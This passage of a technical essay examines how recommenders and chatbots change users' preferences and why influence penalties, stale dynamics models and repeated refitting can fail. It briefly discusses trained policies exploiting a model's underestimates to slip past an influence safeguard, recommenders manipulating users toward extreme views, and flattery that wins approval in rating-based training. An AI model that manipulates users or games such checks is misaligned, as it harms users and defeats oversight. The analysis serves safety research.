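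More importantly, the study doesn't measure preferences or how people respond to answers. Someone could ask the same kinds of question in the same style for six months while gradually coming to accept whatever the chatbot recommends. Their habits would look stable even though their transition law had changed.

### Who is in the public chat logs

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that researchers often use to study chatbot users and train models. Its creators offered free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, in return for permission to share the conversations. The logs in Zhu and colleagues' study of wording also came from WildChat.

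WildChat's users were unusual from the start. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% for Copilot, and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. About 39% of conversations in the full collection open with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that programs sent many of them. Most of these repeated conversations came after August 2024, so the researchers left that period out of their main analysis.

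Over time, Copilot users narrowed the range of goals they pursued, while light and moderate WildChat users widened theirs. Part of this difference may be measurement error, because WildChat identifies users only by a hashed IP address. Several people can share an address, and the same person can use more than one.

A user simulator fitted to WildChat would therefore start with too many enthusiasts, and the error would probably grow as a chatbot spread to everyone else.

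### Claude's experienced users

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic gave more weight to learning. It used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users succeeded more often, however the company made the comparison.

| Conversations compared | Experienced users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
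| All conversations | 5 points |
| Those about the same narrow task | 3 points |
| Those that also match on model, country and type of use | 4 points |

Anthropic considers three explanations: people may learn by doing, early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, or people who had little success may have left. It finds learning by doing intriguing and argues that the comparisons rule out simple versions of the other two, such as experienced users bringing easier tasks.

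The comparisons show that the choice of task accounts for only part of the gap, but they can't separate experience from joining date because all the conversations come from the same week. Someone with six more months of experience that week must have joined six months earlier. The comparisons can't even recover the bends that Okubo could recover from repeated measurements. Anthropic's June report instead used time since joining as a proxy for enthusiasm, because it distinguishes early adopters from later ones.

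Survivorship could also be large enough to matter. In the invented service above, the success rate rose by 5 points in six months just because some users left. Matching conversations by task would not remove this effect if the people who stay are better at phrasing requests for any task. Some evidence suggests that they phrase requests differently, since Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their wording more early on used WildChat for longer.

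The success measure is also uncertain because Claude judged its own conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that GPT-4o-mini often marked WildChat conversations as incomplete because the user had no definite task, such as when the user had only written "Hi". If Claude does the same, part of the experienced users' lead could reflect clearer requests rather than better results.

Both studies found that committed users do better, and they disagree mainly about whether practice is the reason. Hicke and Tomlinson have the stronger evidence because they compared people with their own past, and they found a gain of at most 2% in completed tasks. But they followed nobody for more than six months. Anthropic's experienced group starts at six months, and some of its members had used Claude for almost three years. Learning could be slow, or it could matter more for the demanding work that people bring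 to Claude than for the factual questions that dominated Copilot in 2024. Anthropic could test these possibilities by following the same accounts for a year or more and keeping the early records of people who leave.

### Giving a change to a random group

A randomised experiment avoids comparing early joiners with late ones. If a company picks users at random to receive a change, they will have the same mix of joining dates as the users who don't receive it, and both groups will be observed over the same period. The experiment needs users who never receive the change. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves that when every group eventually gets the change, a standard method can't recover how its effect develops over time.

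Sadeghi and colleagues use such experiments at Microsoft to detect novelty and primacy, the fading and growing effects of a new feature. Their method is called difference-in-differences:

user learning = (treated later − treated at first) − (control later − control at first)

Suppose clicks in the control group rise from 10 to 12 per person as a holiday approaches, while clicks in the treated group rise from 13 to 13.5. The formula gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The treated group's lead falls by half, from 3 clicks to 1.5, even though its clicks rise.

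In one experiment, Microsoft replaced a link to its Outlook website on the msn.com home page with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old website, then learned that the button had changed. A model fitted to the first days would have treated these mistaken clicks as a sign of interest. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

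This method needs only the two groups of an ordinary test, while Google's cookie-cookie-day design needs a new group every day. But it also assumes that the change's effect would be the same on any date if people did not learn. If a feature works better at weekends, the formula can wrongly count that difference as learning. Google's design avoids this by comparing people with different amounts of experience on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues also warn against plotting the effect by how many days each person has used the feature, because the people with the most days are probably the most loyal.

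*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an experiment in which some users of a chatbot platform got an assistant with a "relational" persona. The results show how much an effect can change within three weeks.

| Effect of the persona on | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | +3.4% | +25.4% | +30.4% |
| Variety of users' aims | +4.6% | +56.3% | +51.9% |
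| Total time spent | +9.3% | +6.4% | +2.6% |

A forecast based on the first six days would have been much too low for sessions and too high for time spent. The evidence that aims became more varied is statistically stronger than the evidence that sessions increased. Hicke and Tomlinson found stable habits among Copilot's users, but they measured ordinary use, while the experiment measured how people responded to a new kind of assistant. The results seem at odds, but both could hold if habits are stable only until the product changes.

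None of these outcomes is a preference. Even if the researchers had measured preferences, a growing difference between the groups would not prove that the transition law had changed, because preferences would also keep moving under a fixed law if exposure continued. To test whether the law had changed, the company would need to randomly assign users again after several weeks, giving half of each group a standard week of content and withholding it from the other half, and then compare how far preferences moved.

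The company would then divide each shift by the distance left to the maximum of 1, as in the previous section. Suppose people new to political content start with an interest of 0.30 and gain 0.07 during the test week, while people with long exposure start at 0.50 and gain 0.02. The new group moved 10% of the remaining distance (0.07 / 0.70) and the experienced group moved 4% (0.02 / 0.50), so sensitivity has fallen. Comparing each group with members who skipped the test week also cancels out any drift back towards people's original tastes.

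### Counting the people who leave

Random assignment makes two groups alike only at the start. If a change drives some people away, those remaining in the treated group are no longer comparable with those remaining in the control group. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two effects from the same experiment. The long-term effect covers only people who are still active, while the change in remaining lifetime value covers everyone and counts zero clicks for those who have left.

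People enter the experiment on different days. For each day's entrants, the method compares the treated and control groups after one day, two days and so on. It then averages the results across entry days, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and fits a curve to predict where the effect will settle. To estimate lifetime value, it also fits curves to the share of each group that remains.

The researchers tested the method on 14 days of clicks from 41,768 real users, to which they added an artificial effect. In their scenario, a streaming service puts an advertisement between programmes. People click more at first, then learn to ignore the advertisements, and some leave the service. Among people who stayed, the simulated effect on clicks was +0.32 in the short term and 0.02 in the long term, so the advertisements looked harmless. When departures were included, lifetime value fell by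 0.70. The researchers chose the departure rate themselves, so the result shows how misleading it can be to compare only the people who stayed, but not how many people would leave a real service.

The method was also more precise, with confidence intervals half as wide as those of Google's design and about a third as wide as those of difference-in-differences, which ignores everyone who enters after the first day. But in an earlier simulation by Sadeghi and colleagues, where Google's design had to split its users into 14 groups, difference-in-differences was the more precise of the two. The best method therefore depends partly on how people enter the experiment.

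People who leave a service are harder to include in an average of preferences than in an average of clicks. Their clicks there are correctly counted as zero, but they still have preferences, which the service may have changed. Suppose 30% of a group have left and the rest have an average interest of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for the whole group could be anywhere from 0.35, if those who left have no interest, to 0.65, if they all have the maximum. Narrowing that range would require surveying people after they leave, with their agreement in advance.

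### Keeping a group apart for years

Most experiments last a few weeks, which is too short to show slow changes in people. A holdout is a random group of users from whom a company withholds a feature for much longer. Since 2013, Facebook has assigned about 0.5% of its users, when they sign up, to a group that sees almost no advertisements.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53,166 Facebook users, some from a group shown no advertisements and the rest ordinary users who saw them. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a stated sum, and carried out a random 2% of the choices to encourage honest answers. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

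In both groups, people who had been on Facebook longer valued it more. They may have grown more attached to it, different kinds of people may have joined at different times, or people who never liked it much may have left. The survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. But the holdout rules out advertisements as the main reason, since people who had hardly seen any showed the same pattern. When the researchers split users into thirds by experience, they found no detectable difference between the two groups in any third.

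Survivorship could still bias the result, because the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If advertisements had driven away those who disliked them most, the remaining users could value Facebook as much as the holdout group does. Comparing how many of each group's original members were still active would help check this. The result also depends on the measure used. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but valued it about as much as the holdout group did, so a model that treated time spent as a sign of preference would have inferred a difference that doesn't appear in the valuations.

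A holdout designed to study preference change would give some users a version of the system without a feature that might influence them, such as personalised ranking or a chatbot's memory, and would measure preferences at regular intervals in users with and without it. The group without the feature would show how preferences change on average without its influence, which can't be learned from any one person's record. The result would apply to that feature rather than to AI in general, because a company can't stop people from using a competitor's chatbot.

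To find out whether people's responses change with experience, the company would also have to move a few randomly chosen members of the holdout into the ordinary service each month. It could then compare someone who joined in 2024 and first received personalised ranking in 2026 with someone who joined on the same day and had it throughout. On the date of the comparison, one would have two more years' experience of the feature, a difference that ordinary records never show between people who joined on the same day. This design needs many users. A 0.5% holdout contained more than 14 million people at Facebook, but would contain only 5,000 at a service with a million users, before the company moved anyone out or anyone left.

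## What does a stale model do to a penalty on changing people's preferences?

A company can discourage a recommender from changing users' preferences by penalizing it during training for the changes it causes. The penalty relies on a preference dynamics model to forecast those changes, so it is only as accurate as the model. If users have become easier to influence since the model was fit, the penalty is too small, and the trained policy influences them more than the company meant to allow.

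### How the penalty works

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues score each item that a user picks in three ways: by the user's preferences now, by the user's preferences at the start, and by the preferences the same user would have had by now under a recommender that chose its slates at random. They treat the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender at all. The three scores get equal weight:

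score of item *x* = *x·u*(now) + *x·u*(start) + *x·u*(random)

Suppose a recommender has turned a cooking fan into a follower of political quarrels. An item about a new quarrel scores 0.9 by the user's current preferences, −0.5 by the original ones and −0.4 by those the user would have had under random slates, for a total of zero. A cooking video scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 on the same measures, for a total of 1.8. A recommender trained on engagement alone would show the quarrel, and one trained on the total score would show the cooking video.

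This sum is equivalent to current engagement with a penalty. For each of the two comparison preferences, the penalty is the item's current value minus its value under that preference. Subtracting a third of each penalty from current engagement gives a third of the sum, so both formulas rank policies in the same order.

The method is cautious by design. It treats two paths of preference change as safe and penalises departures from them, so it would penalise some harmless changes even with a perfect model. For example, it would penalise the recommender for helping someone discover a love of chess.

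### What happened in simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained several recommenders on their simulated users. Some maximised the score over the long run, and others, which they call myopic, maximised only the score at the next step. The table gives each recommender's average total, calculated from the users' true preferences.

| Policy | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random slates | Combined |
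|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-run, with penalty, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably resist it. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the increase shows that the training worked but can't show that real people would be better off.

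The first four policies learned directly from the simulated users, which no company could do safely with real ones. The last learned from the fitted model and still scored 15.52, which is encouraging. But the simulated users followed the same transition law in the training data and the final scoring, so this result measures the loss from an imperfect fit and does not measure the effect of staleness.

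Even this fresh model made its largest errors on the most manipulative policies. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-run policy trained on it, but the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised policy was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two policies correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but a safeguard that approves any policy above a fixed score would need accurate estimates.

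### When sensitivity has changed

The law *u*′ = *u* + *b* (*x* − *u*) shows how a change in users would affect a penalty. Each exposure closes a fraction *b* of the gap between the user's preference *u* and the content *x*, so *n* exposures close 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ of it. Suppose a company fitted *b* = 0.10 and deducts 10 points for each unit of predicted preference change. A user whose interest in politics is 0.30 is about to see ten entirely political feeds (*x* = 1). Suppose also that, since the fit, habituation has lowered *b* for some users and reliance has raised it for others. The evidence on individual users makes these changes plausible but doesn't establish them.

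| True *b* | Gap closed by ten exposures | True change in interest | Correct penalty | Penalty from the stale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 65% | 0.46 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 89% | 0.62 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

If the political feeds bring in 5 points more engagement than the alternative, the policy shows them to everyone, because the gain exceeds the penalty of 4.6. With the correct penalty of 6.2 for the most sensitive users, it would not have shown them the feeds. If the feeds bring in only 4 points more, the policy shows them to nobody, although the least sensitive users would have changed too little to justify withholding the feeds.

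A fixed limit has the same problem. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a policy may move preferences in total, relative to a baseline policy, and how far it may move them at any single step. They leave open how large both limits should be. Suppose a company lets a policy close at most half of the gap. If its model uses *b* = 0.10, it can show six political feeds, which close 47% of the gap. The same six feeds close 74% for users whose true *b* is 0.20, who should have seen only three. Users whose true *b* is 0.05 could have seen 13.

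The average would not reveal any of this. With half the users at 0.05 and half at 0.20, ten exposures still close 65% of the gap on average, as the stale model predicts. Kanwal and Tran's limits compare the expected preferences under two policies. If a company computed those expected preferences as averages over all its users, a policy that pushed half of them left and half right could appear to have no influence.

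A network that takes each user's history as input can correct part of the error, but only after that history shows the user changing. By then, some of the influence the penalty was meant to prevent has already happened.

### Why training makes the errors worse

The errors in the table come from applying one wrong number to everybody. Training adds another problem because it favours policies that score well, and a policy can do so by finding content whose influence the model underestimates. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites earlier research on this effect in reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's behaviour. When a policy is trained too heavily to maximize the predicted score, that score stops reflecting the true one.

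Suppose two topics are equally engaging, and the old data gave a *b* of 0.08 for health scares and 0.10 for celebrity gossip. People have since come to rely on the service for medical advice, and the true figure for health scares is now 0.20. A penalised policy will favour health scares because the model still predicts that they change people less. The two topics would have scored equally without the penalty, so the penalty steers the policy towards the more influential one.

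The simulation by Carroll and colleagues hints at this effect, even though nothing in it was stale. Their model's estimate for the unpenalised policy was 2.58 points too high when the policy was trained on the true users, and 3.81 points too high when it was trained on the model. The estimates for both penalised policies were too low, but the estimate was again more favourable for the one trained on the model. With so few policies to compare, this pattern could be due to chance.

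### The uninfluenced user is also an estimate

The third term of the score depends on what a user would have preferred without the recommender's influence. This was easy to learn in the simulation because 40% of the slates in the training data were those the random recommender would have shown. Carroll and colleagues chose the data to represent a company whose past policies had resembled the safe policy. Few real services have shown their users random content on that scale, and people who got a random feed for months would probably leave.

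Existing users are a poor substitute because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, earlier policies have already influenced them, perhaps to the point of extreme views. A forecast that starts from their present preferences therefore misses the damage already done. To address this, Carroll and colleagues use a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under another policy. In their tests, these reconstructed histories were somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasts.

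The baseline also gets harder to estimate as AI systems spread. If 2,000 people in a sample of 10,000 have never used a recommender or chatbot, their average preferences can be estimated fairly well. If only 100 such people are left, the sampling error is about 4.5 times as large. Those 100 are unlikely to be typical, since they may have avoided the technology on principle. They also still talk to friends who use it, which may change their preferences indirectly.

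A company that can't find unexposed people may compare its users with people who use a rival's product. Suppose a feed moves its users' interest in politics from 0.30 to 0.50, a rival feed moves its users from 0.30 to 0.45, and people who used neither would stay at 0.30. The feed's influence is 0.05 measured against the rival's users and 0.20 measured against unexposed people. The first number is correct for the case where only this company switches off its feed and all its users move to the rival. But if every company used that comparison, each would report a small influence even though together they had moved the whole population by a large amount.

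An old baseline can also make the penalty too large. If an election raises everyone's interest in politics by 0.10 and the baseline comes from a quieter year, the penalty includes the whole rise, even though the recommender didn't cause it. The policy could then improve its score by hiding election news.

Some of these difficulties would remain even with perfect data, because the choice of baseline is debatable. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching program might be compared with a human tutor rather than with a student who learned nothing. They add that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. Carroll and colleagues (2024) also measure influence against a policy of doing nothing, and they advise more caution where that policy is hard to define.

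### What a refit cannot decide

Suppose a company refits its model every three months, takes each user's preferences at that time as the new starting point, and limits change to 0.05 per quarter. After two years, a user can have moved from 0.30 to 0.70 without exceeding the limit. The company could keep the original starting point instead, but then it would hold people to what they wanted two years ago, including those who changed their minds for good reasons. New data can show how far the user moved, but not whether the earlier or the later preference should count.

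Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize this with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

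In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state of mind, Bob values being left alone at 10 points per step and being shown conspiracies at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The totals over three steps depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracies |
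|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

The model in this example has no errors, but which policy is better still depends on the row. Refitting the model could correct the entries, for instance if it now took several exposures to convert Bob, but it could not determine which row to use.

The choice can't come from the structure of the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future. The numbers in her case are identical to those in Bob's. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones, and no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers.

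The combined score of 2022 is one way to decide which preferences should count. It adds together three of the eight objectives that the 2024 paper compares, which score by the person's preferences at each moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed naturally. Giving these equal weight is a moral judgement, and each has its own weakness. Scoring by initial preferences can even encourage influence. Suppose, for example, that Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

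One reason to discount a later preference would be that it rests on a mistake, but more logs may not show whether it does. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards are scaled differently. For example, someone who keeps clicking on health scares may overestimate the danger, or may have a family history that makes the stories useful. Passive records fit both explanations, so the paper's approach is to change the rewards deliberately and see how people respond.

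One objective in the 2024 paper avoids choosing a single state of mind to judge a policy by. It accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because Taylor would rate staying stuck as worst in all of them. For Bob and Diana it permits only inaction, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often do so in practice. The objective also needs a list of the states of mind a person can reach, which comes from the dynamics model. If people have begun to form attachments to chatbots that nobody formed when the data were collected, the list omits the attached state, and the objective ignores how an attached user would rate the policy.

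### Doing without a dynamics model

An alternative is to train systems that have no incentive to change people's preferences. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing from a change that would help it only next month, so nobody has to forecast that change. Its click predictions can still go out of date, but the next day's clicks expose the error. Krueger and colleagues see another advantage in removing the incentive to change people rather than adding one to keep them the same. A recommender penalized for every change has an incentive to shield its users from a good argument, but a short-horizon recommender does not.

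In the table of simulated results, the myopic recommender scored 9.69 and the long-run one 6.33 when neither had a penalty. But the myopic recommender still changed its users' preferences a good deal. They picked items worth 5.71 by their current preferences and only 1.99 by their initial ones. A system can change people's preferences without any incentive to do so, just by repeatedly giving them what they clicked on last time.

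Some harmful influence also pays off immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so training a recommender to ignore later effects does nothing to discourage it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Carroll and colleagues see a similar flaw in the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, which rewards one reply at a time, because flattery can win approval within a single reply. A short horizon also rules out useful plans, such as teaching someone a difficult subject over several weeks.

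It is also hard to be sure that a system really ignores the future. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by how long it was expected to keep the user watching in that session. Such a system looks only one recommendation ahead, but the number it maximises depends on everything the user watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show what happens when a company keeps refitting it:

1. The company fits a model that predicts the rest of the session's watching time after each possible recommendation, given how the current policy behaves.
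2. It deploys a new policy that always picks the recommendation with the highest prediction.
3. It collects data under the new policy, refits the model and repeats.

This is a standard procedure in reinforcement learning, and with accurate enough predictions it converges to the policy that is best over the whole session. So the refitting that keeps the predictions up to date also turns a short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. In practice, predictions are noisy and users keep changing, so it's unclear how far any actual service has moved in that direction.

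Krueger and colleagues found a subtler failure in a small game. On each turn, a program chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point, so a program that ignores the future should defect. In three of five runs, a common learning algorithm set to ignore the future cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The algorithm usually repeated its last action, so it mostly tried cooperating just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it attributed those higher rewards to the current move instead of the previous one. The researchers also tested rotating several learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. This stopped long-term strategies from emerging in the small tests where an outer training loop had encouraged them, but it did not work well in the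 simulated news recommender.

A company could also avoid forecasting how preferences change by asking people what they want when they sign up and judging everything it later shows them by those answers. This standard can't go stale in the way a transition law does, but it treats every later change of mind as an error. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot could have reinforced his views.

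These objectives require no forecast, so they avoid the problem of stale ones, but a company that relies on them has no estimate of how much it is changing its users. It could train a short-horizon policy and use a dynamics model only to check the result. The model could still be out of date, but the policy would not have been trained to exploit its errors. That protection weakens if the company tries hundreds of policies and deploys the one with the lowest predicted influence, because the model is likely to underestimate that policy's influence.

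## Does refitting catch up with users who respond to each new version?

When users respond to each new version of a model, refitting it on newer data catches up with them only if they change less each time. Each refit uses data on how people reacted to the previous version, and the refitted model then causes them to change again.

### The condition for settling down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this happens. Let D(*m*) stand for the data that users produce once a company has deployed model *m*. Refitting repeats one step:

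next model = best fit to D(current model)

A model is a stable point if it is the best fit to the data produced by deploying it, because refitting on that data returns the same model. Suppose a bank charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the next version of the model learns from defaults that the first version helped to cause.

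Refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε × β / γ < 1

The first constant, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one dataset into the other. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the fitting error around its lowest point, and a sharply curved error pins down the best fit. The second, β, limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the data or the model change. (It has nothing to do with the β of the choice model.)

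The ratio β/γ limits how far the best fit moves when the data move by one unit. The product εβ/γ therefore limits the size of each change in the model relative to the previous change. If the product is 0.5, each refit at least halves the distance to the stable point, so ten refits shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000. If the product is 0.95, the same reduction can take 135 refits.

Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which only one of the conditions fails, yet refitting never converges. The error of a large neural network, such as the transformer that Carroll and colleagues trained, does not curve upwards everywhere in the way the theorem requires. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that refitting such models will converge, although refitting may still work.

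### A model with one number

Suppose the whole model is a single number *m*, the forecast of how far a standard week of political content will shift the average user's interest. The true average shift is *a* + *em*, where *e* is the effect of the forecast on the users. Fitting by least squares returns the average of the data, so each refit gives

*m*′ = *a* + *em*

The forecast affects users through the policy. If a high forecast leads to a large penalty, the policy shows less political content. People who seldom see this content may not tire of it, and so may respond more strongly when they do see it. In that case *e* is positive. If the company instead reacts to a high forecast by adding warnings that make people resist the content, *e* is negative.

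The stable point, *a*/(1 − *e*), is the value that the formula leaves unchanged. Each refit multiplies the gap between the forecast and this point by *e*. Here β equals γ, so the general condition for convergence becomes |*e*| < 1. In all four rows below, the stable point is 0.10 and the first forecast is 0.12.

| *a* | *e* | After 1 refit | 2 refits | 3 refits | 4 refits | 5 refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
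| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| −0.02 | 1.2 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.150 |
| 0.22 | −1.2 | 0.076 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.141 | 0.050 |

In the last two rows, a stable point exists, but refitting moves the forecast away from it. If *e* is 1, the forecast changes by *a* at every refit, so it has no stable point unless *a* is 0.

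A safeguard with a fixed limit can cause a different failure, in which refitting alternates between two forecasts. Suppose the company blocks political content whenever the forecast shift exceeds 0.10. People who see the content every week come to rely on it and shift by 0.15, while people who rarely see it shift by 0.05 in small tests. A forecast of 0.05 lets the content through, so the next refit gives 0.15. The company then blocks the content, and the following refit gives 0.05 again. No forecast is stable, because users' behaviour jumps at the limit. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

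### The stable model and the most accurate one

A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but another model might have a lower error on the data that *it* would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error on its own data performatively optimal. Their example, a biased coin, is easy to restate in terms of clicks.

Two groups of equal size see a political post. Without any influence from the forecast, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would click. The first group's click rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point its forecast is above 50%, and the second group's falls by 0.2 points for every point its forecast is below 50%.

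| | Forecast for the first group | Share who click | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated by more than six points, but the exaggeration pushes people towards more predictable behaviour, which reduces the total error by more than the wrong forecast adds. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this incentive with their number-guessing program. A safeguard that needs a correct forecast of influence works better with the stable model, even though that model scores worse.

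The two models are close when users respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the models is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the error can change as the data change.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show how large the difference can become. If the model affects only the average of the data, as in the one-number example, the stable model is also the optimal one. If it affects the spread as well, the stable model's error is higher by the fraction

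σ² / (1 − *e*)²

where σ is the increase in the standard deviation of the data for each unit of *m*. With *e* = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the excess is 4%. With *e* = 0.9 and the same σ, the error doubles.

The paper calls this a catastrophic failure of refitting, but it matters less for a safeguard. In the first row of the earlier table, suppose individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.02 + 0.5*m*. The stable forecast is 0.10, and users shift by 0.10 on average. The optimal forecast is 0.03. It halves the squared error because users then vary less, but they shift by 0.065 on average, so a penalty based on that forecast would be less than half the right size.

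Kabra and Patel's other result is a problem for a safeguard too. If every refit uses the same number of users, sampling errors pass from one version to the next and the model never settles exactly. In the one-number case, the variance of the forecast ends up at

(variance from one sample) / (1 − *e*²)

At *e* = 0.9, the typical error is 2.3 times the error from a single sample. The error eventually disappears if each refit uses more data than the last, or if the penalty for departing from the previous version keeps growing.

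### When users respond strongly

A penalty can also make refitting converge when *e* is above 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome has some part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, plus a part proportional to the prediction. Adding a penalty of strength δ on large predictions changes the refitting rule to

*m*′ = (*a* + *em*) / (1 + δ)

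which converges whenever |*e*| < 1 + δ. Hardt concludes that even if a click depends 90% on how prominently a site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated refitting will eventually settle on quality.

Refitting in this way recovers a ranking of topics by influence. Suppose *e* = 1.2 for two topics, with *a* = 0.02 for cooking and 0.04 for politics. A penalty of δ = 0.5 leads to forecasts of 0.067 for cooking and 0.133 for politics, and δ = 1 leads to 0.025 and 0.050. Politics comes out twice as influential under both penalties, but the size of the forecasts depends on the penalty the company chose.

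The penalised forecasts are also too low. With δ = 0.5, users shift by 0.10 and 0.20, which is 1.5 times what the model predicts. Multiplying the forecasts by 1 + δ corrects this, and a safeguard that used the uncorrected forecasts would permit too much influence. If *e* differs between topics, even the ranking can change under Hardt's formulas.

### Users who adjust gradually

So far, users have responded fully to each version before the next refit. Habituation and reliance can take weeks, so a company that refits soon after a launch fits its model to people who are still adjusting. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In their simplest example, where *d* is the value that the data take,

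*d*′ = 1 + ε*d* + ε*m*

If the company leaves one model in place, the data settle at (1 + ε*m*)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.6, raising *m* by one unit moves the data by 0.6 in the first round and by 1.5 in the long run. Refitting then diverges, although the first response looks small enough for it to converge. Convergence in this example requires ε < 1/2, whereas the theory without memory requires only ε < 1. The general condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

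Slow adjustment by users can also help. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, users complete a fixed fraction of their remaining response in each round. In the last row of the table, the forecast swung ever more widely because *e* was −1.2. If those users get only halfway before each refit, the distance to the stable point is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.1 each time, and the forecast settles almost at once. The swings would return if each refit waited for users to finish adjusting.

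Brown and colleagues also analyse delayed refitting, in which the company keeps each version in place until users have nearly settled. The calculation below uses *e* = 0.5 and assumes that users complete 20% of their remaining response each round.

| To remove 99% of the initial error | Refit every round | Refit every ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refits | 44 | 8 |
| Rounds | 44 | 80 |

Their simulation of loan applicants gave the same pattern. They made three copies of 18,357 real credit records and had one group adapt to each new scoring model immediately, one a round late and one two rounds late. At the two weaker of three response strengths, refitting every third round needed fewer refits to reach a stable point than refitting every round, but refitting every round took less time at all three. At those two weaker strengths, both methods also reached high accuracy long before the model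 stopped changing, so a company that cares only about accuracy may not need to wait for a stable point.

The researchers acknowledge the limits of these conditions. A company has no clear way to check that its users follow any fixed rule of response, let alone measure how sensitive that rule is.

### Refitting a policy instead of a prediction

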